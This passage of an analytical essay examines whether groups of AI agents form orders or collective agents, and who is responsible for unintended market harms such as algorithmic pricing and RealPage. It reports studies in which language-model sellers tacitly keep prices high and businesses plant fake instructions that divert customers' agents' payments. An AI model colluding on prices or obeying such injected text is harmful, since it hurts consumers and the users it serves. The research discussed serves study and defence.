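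Chaining such auctions can create a bubble. If the previous winner receives the highest bid but the new winner pays only the second-highest, the difference is money that nobody paid in. Chaining can also keep a worse program in control. Suppose acting is worth 1 to one program and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing, while the second would have to pay 100 to take over, so neither has a reason to change its bid.

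Chang and colleagues solved this by including at least two copies of every program. The copies value each state equally, so when they bid honestly, the two highest bids are the same and no money appears. They proved that honest bidding is then a Nash equilibrium (no program can gain by changing only its own bid) and that the system as a whole makes the best possible decisions. The proof doesn't guarantee that the programs will learn to bid honestly. In a simulation where the system had to move along a chain of states to reach a reward, the versions without copies failed to learn the best route, and the most successful version had copies.

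Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built a similar economy from language-model agents. All the agents use the same model but have different instructions. They pay rent, and new agents replace those that run out of money. The system also makes slightly altered copies of rich agents. A newcomer automatically bids just above its rivals the first time it can act, so it gets at least one chance.

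On a set of mathematics problems, an economy of agents that could each write only short answers went from 15.9% correct before training to 57.0% in its best run. The same model scored 51.9% working alone without those limits. But the economy averaged 43.9% across runs, so on this task the claim that it beats a single agent depends on the best run. It did better on other tasks, such as a test of financial research, where it scored 60%, compared with 45% for a single agent with access to all the tools.

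Chang and colleagues write that "the society of agents is itself an agent", which seems reasonable for their system. If its programs bid honestly, the system takes the same actions as a single agent pursuing the reward. If the designer moves the reward and the programs learn their new values, the system's actions change accordingly. So it should pass the causal test, although it has no spokesman and each program pursues only its own profit.

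In Chang's system, all profit ultimately comes from a reward that the designer attached to one objective, so we need to mention that objective to explain why these particular programs are profitable. Pettit could object that the wish for profit explains everything here too, as it does in the wheat market. But the wheat market has no objective besides those of its traders, who have tastes and plans of their own.

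The auction also helps to unify the system, because only one program can act at a time. In effect, the winner buys the whole world, changes it and sells it on. In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) point out that a baker in a real market can buy flour without pricing everything else. They propose a "wide" market, in which programs own separate goods and many can act at once, but they haven't yet shown how well it would learn.

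They also suggest that a designer could replace the reward with consumers who bid for the states of the world they like. The designer would then not give the system a single objective. As in the Fisher market, what the system achieved would depend on what the consumers wanted and how much each could spend.

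## What orders do AI agents form without a designer?

Chang and colleagues' auction acts as one agent because somebody designed it around a single reward. But separate people and firms will deploy many AI agents that interact without anyone giving the whole group an objective. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues distinguish economies of AI agents that people build on purpose from those that emerge as agents trade. They also ask how permeable such an economy is, meaning how much events inside it can affect the human economy and vice versa.

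The distinction between built and emergent economies is about how they began and, as with human orders, doesn't settle how they work afterward. A company can build a marketplace and leave the pattern of trade to the traders, and an economy that nobody planned could come under the control of one large firm. So far, researchers have mostly watched AI agents in settings that somebody designed, where only patterns within the setting, such as a habit or a price level, could emerge unplanned. Such a pattern might serve a goal of the group or come from mutual adjustment alone.

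### A shared letter that nobody chose

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents each picked a letter from a list, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its own last five rounds, and its instructions described a game with one partner, so it had no way of knowing that it belonged to a population.

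A typical population had 24 agents, all running on the same model and choosing from a list of ten letters. With three of the four models, nearly all the agents were using the same letter by the fifteenth round. Populations of 200 also agreed on a letter in about as many rounds.

This resembles the telephone convention in Oberlin, since each agent does best to use the common letter as long as the others do. But it doesn't meet Lewis's definition of a convention, which requires common knowledge. No agent had any expectation about the group, so only an outside observer could see the convention.

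Ashery and colleagues then reduced the list to two letters, Q and M. To measure the bias of single agents, they recorded thousands of first choices by agents with no memory of earlier rounds. They compared these choices with the letters that 40 populations of each model settled on. They also tested how many "committed" agents, which always played the other letter, were needed to overturn a settled convention.

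| Model | First choices of M | Populations that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 1 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 0 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 11 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

None of the first choices differed significantly from an even split, yet both Llama 3 models settled on M every time. The result for Claude is much weaker, because a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as its 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

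The bias develops over the first few rounds. Agents nearly always repeat a letter that has just succeeded and switch after a failure. With Llama 3.1, this keeps the second round close to even:

| What the agent remembers | Chance that it plays M next |
|---|---|
| It played Q and its partner played M | 95.1% |
| It played M and its partner played Q | 0.5% |
| Both played Q | 0.3% |
| Both played M | 99.0% |
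| Average | 48.7% |

The symmetry breaks in the third round. An agent that has failed twice and whose last partner played M plays M 85% of the time, but an agent with the same history with M and Q swapped plays Q only 45% of the time. As M becomes more common, it succeeds more often, so more agents keep it.

Each member leans towards M when its memories are mixed, so it is slightly misleading to say that the group has a bias its members lack. A researcher could detect this leaning in a single agent by giving it an invented history, but would miss it by testing only agents with no history. Ashery and colleagues reasonably conclude that developers should test groups of agents as well as individual ones.

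The Llama 3.1 populations come closest to looking as if they had a goal. Even when every agent remembered only Q, the population drifted to M without any committed agents. The agents' shared way of responding to mixed memories explains this drift without supposing that the group wanted M. Each agent was trying to match one partner, and nothing in the population tracked how close it was to agreement.

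### Two sellers that avoid a price war

In the naming game, agreement benefits every player, but sellers who keep prices high benefit at their customers' expense, and people naturally suspect them of acting together. Economists who study pricing software often call this collusion even if nobody has agreed to anything. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes "autonomous algorithmic collusion" as outcomes above the competitive level that algorithms produce without being designed to collude. By that definition, two sellers can collude without forming a group that has decided anything.

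Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, looked for collusion among agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4. In each run, two agents sold competing products for 300 periods. Each period, an agent set its price, saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next turn. Fish and colleagues told each agent to maximise long-run profit. They didn't suggest cooperating or mention that the rival was a computer program, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

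If each unit costs $1 to make, the demand formula in the experiment gives these profits per period:

| Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| $1.72 | $1.92 | $41 | $23 |

The competitive price is $1.47, because at that price neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing its price alone. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge $1.92. At that price each separate seller can gain by undercutting the other, as the last row shows.

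The GPT-4 agents charged more than the competitive price under two sets of instructions, each tested in 21 runs. The first set reminded them not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and these pairs charged the most, earning joint profits close to a monopolist's. The second set mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, and those agents charged about $1.69 on average. When Fish and colleagues repeated the test of the first set in February 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2, the average price was $1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. They also told some GPT-4 agents given the second set that earlier profit is better than later profit. This should make a rational seller more willing to undercut, but prices hardly changed.

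The pairs don't seem to have pursued joint profit as a single owner would. Some charged more than $1.92, which made both sellers worse off than the monopoly price would have. When the two sellers had different instructions, the one whose instructions mentioned the advantages of low prices charged less and earned more, at its rival's expense. A monopolist would have no reason to shift profit from one of its products to the other. So the pairs would probably fail the formal test for a collective agent, at least if the test covered changes in the sellers' instructions.

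The evidence for a representation inside each seller is better. The agents sometimes mentioned price wars in their notes, nearly always as something to avoid. Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to earlier periods and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price was about 4 cents higher on average than in the original run. When the sentence was about undercutting the competitor, the price was about 4 cents lower. Erasing the original notes may have had some effect too, but the opposite results suggest that the content of the sentences mattered. Each agent's price therefore depended partly on the content of its notes about its rival, and the two agents shared no notes.

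The threat of a price war may also have been weaker than the notes implied. In runs with the first set of instructions, an agent tended to cut its price by about 1 cent after its rival cut by 10 cents, and about half of any such change carried over to the next period. If one seller stayed 20 cents below $1.92 indefinitely, these averages imply that the other would cut its price by only about 4 cents. The undercutter would then earn about $39 a period, still more than $34. This calculation isn't conclusive, because averages can hide much harsher responses to large cuts. But it seems possible that each seller kept its price high for fear of a war that the other wouldn't have started, just as grocers might all close on Sundays because each overestimates how much the others would disapprove of opening.

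*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found another way for agents to avoid competing. Its agents sold several goods, choosing quantities instead of prices, and divided up the market. With two goods, one seller might concentrate on apples and the other on pears. The sellers could produce what looks like an agreement if each simply moved away from whatever the other was already selling.

Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which agents could communicate other than through prices, and did so to collude. If such agents agreed on a price and held one another to it, they would have made a joint commitment. That would be much closer to what Pettit requires of a group agent than two sellers watching each other's prices would be.

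### A marketplace where speed beats price

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) describe a market they built at Microsoft with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by AI agents. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives offers and pays for one. The businesses were imaginary Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in another.

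A customer values an order that meets all her requirements at twice the average price of the items, and any other order at nothing. Suppose the meal she wants costs $10 on average. She values it at $20, so buying it for $9 leaves her $11 better off. If she buys a cheaper meal from a restaurant without the parking she needs, she loses whatever she paid.

When Bansal and colleagues gave the customers' agents the three best matches for each request, the strongest models came close to the highest possible total benefit. They did worse when they had to write their own searches. Lengthening the list of results from 3 to 100 cut the total benefit further, by about 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to use little reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, which won 60% to 100%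 of the time depending on the model and the type of business, while third offers rarely won.

The researchers calculated the total benefit, and no agent was trying to raise it. There may also have been little coordination. In this design, one customer's order doesn't seem to use up anything another customer wants, and a restaurant that loses a sale doesn't change its menu or prices in response. Polanyi tested for coordination by asking whether isolating the members would change the total. By that test, these customers look more like the women shelling peas than like scientists.

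Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their agents didn't learn from past trades. They expect that businesses that did learn would gain more from replying faster than from improving what they sell. That would be a spontaneous order in the full sense, because each business would be adapting to the others. But it would serve customers badly, since they would get quick replies when they wanted good food at a low price.

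### How much of Moltbook was the agents' own?

The best-known gathering of AI agents outside the laboratory is Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit that opened in January 2026. Agents there appeared to found a religion called Crustafarianism, invent a secret language and declare humanity obsolete. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts over two million registered agents and describes the site as having no human users taking part in the interactions.

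That description is hard to accept. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that security researchers traced a claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts. Journalists also found that a flaw in the site let people post as any agent. In Tomašev's terms, Moltbook was extremely permeable, so patterns there could easily have come from outside.

Li tried to use the timing of posts to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. Most agents used software that woke them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. An owner who told an agent to post immediately would disturb that rhythm. For each account, Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give about 0.18, while gaps of half an hour, half an hour, 1 hour and 14 hours give about 1.44, although the average gap is 4 hours in both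 cases. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as under human influence.

| Li's classification | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Autonomous | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 29.9% |
| Under human influence | 54.8% |

These figures cover only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, fewer than one in five of the agents in the data. Timing is also an uncertain guide to whether a person or the agent controls the posting. A person can schedule posts at regular intervals, and an agent can post irregularly because its computer keeps crashing. Li found no relationship between timing and either promotional language in the posts or details of the accounts' owners. That left a 44-hour shutdown of the site as the main check. But Li writes in one place that accounts under human influence returned first, and in another that the autonomous ones resumed before people re-engaged.

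Li also has evidence that doesn't depend on the exact percentages. Four accounts wrote about a third of the comments in the first part of the data, almost all of them on a single day. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. This suggests that a person or a small team was running the accounts from a script. Yet their comments varied more in content than those of ordinary accounts, so varied writing is poor evidence that agents are independent.

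Li also looked for the account that started each of six themes that had made headlines, and none was clearly autonomous. Talk of consciousness, Crustafarianism and the promotion of cryptocurrency all began with accounts that posted at irregular times. Writing about "my human" came from suggestions in the site's instructions to agents. Hostility to humanity began with an account whose posting pattern was unclear, but it became about seven times rarer after the shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents. So people probably started most of what looked like a movement among the agents, though we can't say exactly how much of the site's activity came from people.

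Agents responded to one another, but mostly in shallow ways. In Li's data, about 94% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only about 1% of the time. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the exchanges may have been a "thin simulacrum" of human conversation. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds many of the statistical regularities of human online communities among about 185,000 active agents. Such regularities can occur without much conversation, since a site can still have a few hugely popular posts and many neglected ones.

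*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 AI agents on the forum Moltbook for a month. Agents adopted the customs of the community they were posting in and objected when others broke them. They also posted more after one of their posts was popular, and drifted away from the personalities their owners had given them. If this holds for agents that nobody was prompting, Moltbook had something like Bicchieri's social norms. That would not by itself make Moltbook an agent, because members of a group can enforce norms without the group having a goal, as people do in a bus queue.

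The case for a shared goal would be stronger if, for example, agents on a forum divided up a task without instructions and reassigned the work whenever one of them dropped out.

### When the members are copies

Ann and Bob could work out where the parcel was because they had searched different places. Copies of one AI model can pool information in the same way if each has seen something different. But they are likely to judge the same evidence alike and make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than agreement among people who think differently.

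*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, which excludes agreement that arises because both know the answer. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time when both erred. The study found that errors were substantially more correlated between models that were individually accurate, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. Some of this correlation may arise because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The study compared different models, but copies of a single model presumably share even more of their errors.

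A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a question has two possible answers, which seem equally likely beforehand, and each agent is right 80% of the time. In the middle case below, the agents judge independently on half of all questions, and on the other half they all give whatever answer one of them would have given. If every agent gives the same answer, the chance that it is right is:

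| Number of agents | Fully independent | Same judgment half the time | Always the same judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 86% | 80% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 82% | 80% |

In the middle case, ten agents who all agree are slightly less convincing than three who do. Ten independent agents rarely agree completely, so when they do, they are more likely to be repeating a single judgment.

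Shared dispositions can also make a whole market fail at once. In Magentic Marketplace, some businesses wrote fake instructions to customers' agents into their own descriptions. With the more vulnerable models, this often diverted all the payments to the dishonest business. If customers had used a mixture of models, the same trick would probably have fooled only some of them. The naming game may have a similar weakness. Every agent in a population leaned towards the same letter, and Ashery and colleagues did not test populations that mixed models with different leanings.

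A market of copies may also be worse at learning. Copies with the same information would probably hold the same belief, and the Kelly market can't learn when all its traders believe the same thing. Its forecasts would then improve only if the copies changed their beliefs.

The same similarity makes it easy to see a group agent where there is none. If a thousand firms use one model to set prices and its developer releases a new version, they may all raise their prices on the same morning. The new version would have caused the increases, just as a shared defect can make every clock in a batch lose a minute a day, but it would look as if the firms had decided together.

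## Who is responsible for outcomes that nobody intended?

If a thousand firms raise their prices on the same morning because they all use one model, their customers will want to hold someone responsible. Perhaps no firm intended the general rise, and the market isn't an agent that could have intended it. Hayek thought that in many cases like this, people are wrong to look for a culprit. He was writing about incomes, and he used the argument to reject the idea of social justice.

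### Hayek's argument

Hayek's *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, describes a village where most people can live only by fishing, or, if they are women, by cleaning fish. Hayek called it a misfortune to be born there, but he thought it made no sense to call it unjust. "Who is supposed to have been unjust?" he asked. The argument behind this question goes roughly as follows:

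1. Only people's conduct, and the rules that govern it, can be just or unjust. We can call a state of affairs unjust only if someone is responsible for bringing it about or allowing it to come about.
2. Nobody is responsible for the distribution of incomes in a market. It results from millions of separate decisions, and nobody intends or foresees it.
3. So the distribution is neither just nor unjust.

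He said more briefly in a Sydney lecture the same year, published by the Centre for Independent Studies, that "there can be no distributive justice where no one distributes."

Hayek didn't think markets reward merit, and he regretted that popular writers had defended free enterprise by claiming they do. He admitted that market incomes would often look very unjust if someone had deliberately assigned them. He compared the market to a game of skill and luck, in which we can insist that nobody cheats but can't sensibly demand that the results be just.

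The first premise is plausible. A drought is bad for farmers, but it isn't unjust unless someone could and should have prevented it. But the premise covers what people allow as well as what they do. Lister (2011) points out in *The 'Mirage' of Social Justice* that Hayek soon drops this part and writes as if only intended or foreseen results could be unjust. Poverty that nobody caused on purpose may still be unjust if someone has a duty to relieve it and doesn't. The sociologist Steven Lukes, whom Lister quotes, made the same objection.

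The second premise is weaker. Suppose a club runs a game for two players, one with €10 and the other with €90. They bet €1 at a time on a fair coin until one of them has all the money. Nobody cheats, and nobody can predict how a particular game will end. But the poorer player wins only one game in ten, so in 1,000 games, about 900 of the poorer players will lose all their money. The club could prevent this by ending every game after nine tosses.

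In *Social Justice, Labour and the New Right* (1993), the political theorist Raymond Plant argued against Hayek's followers that we are responsible for the foreseeable results of what we do as well as the intended ones. If people who enter a market with the least will probably leave it with the least, those who could arrange things differently share responsibility for that. Plant added that people who recommend markets for their benefits can't also say that nobody can foresee what markets do. Hayek's own writing supports this point, since he explained that people kept market institutions because they found that these improved the prospects of all or most.

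A follower of Hayek could reply that we can foresee only the general pattern, not what will happen to a particular person. That is also true of the coin game, but the complaint about the game is about its general pattern, which we can foresee.

In *Hayek, social justice, and the market*, the philosopher Edward Feser defended Hayek against several critics. He maintained that an injustice requires some agency responsible for it, and that one critic had confused Hayek's case against social justice with his case for the market. Separating the two cases is useful because foreseeing an outcome doesn't make anyone responsible for it. A weather forecaster, for example, isn't responsible for a drought she foresees. But the responsible agency doesn't have to be the market. In the coin game, it is the club, which knows how the games tend to end and can change the rules.

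In another of Plant's examples, the wind has blown a small child face down into a pool, and I am the only person who can pull the child out. If I walk past, it is no defence that the wind did it. Hayek had noticed that such duties are rare in law because it is hard to state a general rule about who has to help. It is harder to say who must help the poor, since millions of people could, but a government can solve this problem by taxing them all. Hayek accepted that a government may provide an income for people who can't support themselves in the market.

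### Judging the rules instead of the results

The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), applied principles of justice to what he called the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions and the way they shape people's prospects. One of his principles allows inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off. Suppose a legislature can choose between two sets of rules for property, contracts and taxes, and that equal numbers of people will end up with each of three incomes, in thousands of euros:

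| | Lowest | Middle | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules A | 10 | 30 | 80 | 40 |
| Rules B | 15 | 28 | 62 | 35 |

Someone who accepts Rawls's principle will favour Rules B, while someone who wants the highest average income will favour Rules A. Neither has to know who will get which income, and people remain free to choose their own work under either set of rules.

Hayek said that he had "no basic quarrel" with Rawls. Both rejected the idea of picking out a just distribution among particular people, and Hayek agreed that the design of political institutions raises a genuine problem of justice. This is a large concession because, as Lister observes, legislatures can define property and contract in different ways without abolishing the market, and some of these ways raise the lowest incomes more than others. He quotes examples from the political theorist David Miller, including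 laws against discrimination, changes to tenants' rights and bans on price-fixing. *Is Social Justice a Mirage?* (2023), a chapter in a book from the Independent Institute, likewise accepts that a thorough critique of social justice has to deal with rules that predictably favour some players.

As well as claiming that the market is not an agent, Hayek therefore has to claim that either nobody controls its rules or nobody could use them to change the pattern of incomes without doing more harm than good. He can hardly say that nobody controls the rules in a modern state, because he accepted that a spontaneous order could rest entirely on deliberately made rules. He did argue that using the rules to change incomes would do more harm than good, because governments that pursue social justice will have to control more and more of what people do. Lister finds this slippery slope implausible. Their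 disagreement is about politics and economics, and it would be much the same if the market had a mind.

Hayek's argument has more force where no one has authority over the rules, as in much of world trade. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young addressed such cases in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), arguing that obligations of justice arise from the social processes that connect people, not only from a shared government. She held that everyone who contributes to a process that produces injustice has some responsibility to help change it. On this view, a shopper who buys a cheap shirt from a factory that locks its fire doors has some of that responsibility, though a court shouldn't punish her as if she had locked them herself. People share this responsibility for future change, and they meet it mostly by organising with others.

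Young's account leaves it unclear how much each person has to do. It also assumes that a process can produce injustice, and Feser would ask who committed it. A defender of Young could answer that people commit it together by failing to build institutions they could have built, but this answer works only if they were able to build them.

Cowen (2020) argues that if we share the blame for the bad results of processes we take part in, we must also share the credit for the good ones, such as the goods that millions of workers produce every year. That seems fair, and it is a reason to be careful about changing the rules. But people who share the credit for a process's good results still have to fix its faults.

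### Why competitors may charge the same price

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. A plaintiff must show that competitors agreed, although the agreement can be unspoken. The Supreme Court held in 1954 that parallel behaviour is not by itself an agreement, and in 2007 that a complaint must include facts that suggest one.

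Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each pays $3.00 a gallon and sells 1,000 gallons a day at $3.10, so each makes $100 a day. One morning the first raises its price to $3.20. If the second keeps its old price, the first will lose customers and have to lower its price again. If the second follows, and drivers buy as much as before, each will make $200 a day. The second owner can work this out after seeing the new price across the road. If the two owners had agreed on $3.20 by telephone, they would have committed a crime, but drivers would have paid the same.

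The lawyer Donald Turner gave the best-known reason for this difference in 1962. He thought courts would have no sensible order to give. They could hardly tell the second owner to ignore a sign he can see, and if they told him what to charge, they would be regulating prices. Richard Posner, later a judge, replied in 1969 that sellers who keep prices high in this way have in effect accepted one another's offers and can choose to stop. The courts have mostly sided with Turner and, like Hayek, judge what each seller did rather than the resulting price.

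Pricing software makes it easier to reach high prices without an agreement. An owner who raises her price first may lose a day's customers before her rival responds. If both use programs that check prices every minute, she risks almost nothing. The language-model sellers that kept prices high in Fish and colleagues' experiment had no information about each other except their prices, so a plaintiff would struggle to find an agreement between them.

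Competitors can also all take advice from the same program. Each then has a contract with the software company but perhaps none with the others. In 1939 the Supreme Court found an agreement among film distributors who had each gone along with the same proposal from a cinema chain, knowing that the others had received it. But in August 2025 a federal appeals court held that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software.

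### RealPage and the new state laws

The most important American case about shared pricing software concerns RealPage, whose program recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and eight states sued the company in August 2024. According to REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software*, the plaintiffs alleged that the program used private information from competing landlords and had features that limited rent cuts, and that RealPage hosted meetings where landlords shared such information.

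Private information matters because a landlord couldn't learn it by watching his rivals. Suppose a rival advertises flats at $1,500 but quietly lets them for $1,350 because many are empty. A landlord who sees only the advertisements may cut his own rent to be safe. A program that has both landlords' real rents and vacancies can show each of them when a cut is unnecessary.

RealPage settled in November 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the settlement would stop the software from using competitively sensitive information to set rents. A federal court has to approve such settlements. Perlman (2026), in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, reported on 1 May that the government was still defending the deal against a group that wanted tougher enforcement.

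The cases against several landlords have advanced. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 homes, agreed to stop using software that bases its recommendations on private data and to stop asking other landlords for such data (Courthouse News). A judge approved Greystar's settlement with the Justice Department in March 2026 (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). In June the court entered a final judgment covering another landlord, LivCor, which had reached a $7 million settlement with nine states (summarized by MLex). In July the Justice Department filed its explanation of a proposed settlement with a third, Willow Bridge.

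These settlements change what information the software and the landlords may use. They avoid a ruling on whether landlords who follow the same program's advice have thereby agreed with each other. Landlords may still watch public listings and respond to them, as the petrol stations do.

California and New York changed their laws in October 2025. California's law, in force since January 2026, forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and forbids coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. It also makes lawsuits under the state's antitrust law easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. New York's law covers only rented homes but goes further. It forbids landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that collects and analyses data from several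 landlords, and it doesn't require proof that the landlords agreed among themselves.

New York's approach is close to Plant's. Anyone who uses or sells such software can foresee how it tends to affect rents and can choose not to use or sell it. A court can hold each of them responsible without first deciding whether the landlords formed a group with a single intention. The drawback is that the law may also apply to software that would have lowered some rents, for example by showing landlords that their flats were priced too high to let.

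### When the sellers are AI agents

Suppose a hundred landlords hand their pricing to AI agents on an online marketplace. The agents all run on one company's model and see only public listings. Nobody tells them to cooperate, but rents rise by 10%. At least three kinds of people could have known something about the danger and done something about it:

| | What they could find out | What they could change |
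|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | How its agents set prices when many of them compete | The agents' training and default instructions |
| The landlords who deploy the agents | Whether their own rents rise while flats stand empty | Their agent's instructions, or a limit on the rents it may ask |
| The owner of the marketplace | Whether rents across the marketplace rise together | How quickly and how fully agents can see one another's rents |

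Even if any one of these changes would have kept rents down, none of the three parties is excused because another could have acted. One party's blame doesn't reduce another's. If a doctor prescribes a fatal dose and a pharmacist carelessly hands it over, each is fully to blame. But it matters what each party could reasonably have known. A landlord with one flat may not know that a hundred others use the same model, whereas the marketplace's owner can see every listing.

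Could the agents as a group also be responsible? List (2018), in *Group agency and social ontology*, counts responsibility among the questions that group agency raises. He took it up for AI in "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021), which compares AI systems to corporations, since both are agents with goals that aren't human beings. He and Pettit had proposed that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it

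- faces a choice that matters morally,
- can understand the choice and judge which options are right, and
- has enough control to choose between them.

List tentatively concluded that AI systems, like corporations, could meet the conditions for being responsible. These are harder to meet than the conditions for having goals. For example, List and Pettit's robot has the goal of setting cylinders upright, but it can't judge whether it should.

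The hundred pricing agents don't meet the conditions as a group. A single agent might be able to write a sensible paragraph about whether a rent is fair, but the group has no way to judge rents and then act on that judgment. An automated corporation that reviewed its own decisions, answered complaints and changed its policies in response would come closer, and would have something like Pettit's conversability. Passing Jørgensen and colleagues' test wouldn't be enough, because a group could pass it without being able to tell right from wrong.

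A court that votes separately on three premises can find a man liable even though every judge thinks he isn't, and each judge can truthfully say that she voted as she thought right. Pettit has argued that if we blamed only individuals in such cases, people could organise themselves so that serious harm was never anyone's fault. That is a good reason to hold some groups responsible, and it is why companies can be liable for what no single employee decided.

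But naming a group can also help people avoid blame. The owner of the marketplace might say that the agents formed a cartel on their own and that he had no part in it. Punishing the agents would then hardly affect him, since he could delete them and start new ones the next day. Suing them might also achieve little. If an automated company has €1,000 and causes €50,000 of damage, its victims will recover at most 2% of their losses unless someone else has to pay.

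List's proposal reduces this danger. He suggested that where the stakes are high, regulators should allow autonomous systems only if they function as moral agents or if some arrangement transfers liability for what they do. For example, the owner of the automated company might have to insure it or promise to cover its debts. The hundred landlords can't bear responsibility as a group, so only the second option is available in their case.

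Even so, there will be harms that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. If rents rose the first time anyone let AI agents set them, and careful testing hadn't revealed the risk, Hayek's word "misfortune" might be right. Someone might still owe the tenants compensation, just as a firm may have to pay for damage that wasn't its fault. But once the developer and the marketplace's owner know what happened, they can foresee that it may happen again, and if they change nothing, they are allowing it.
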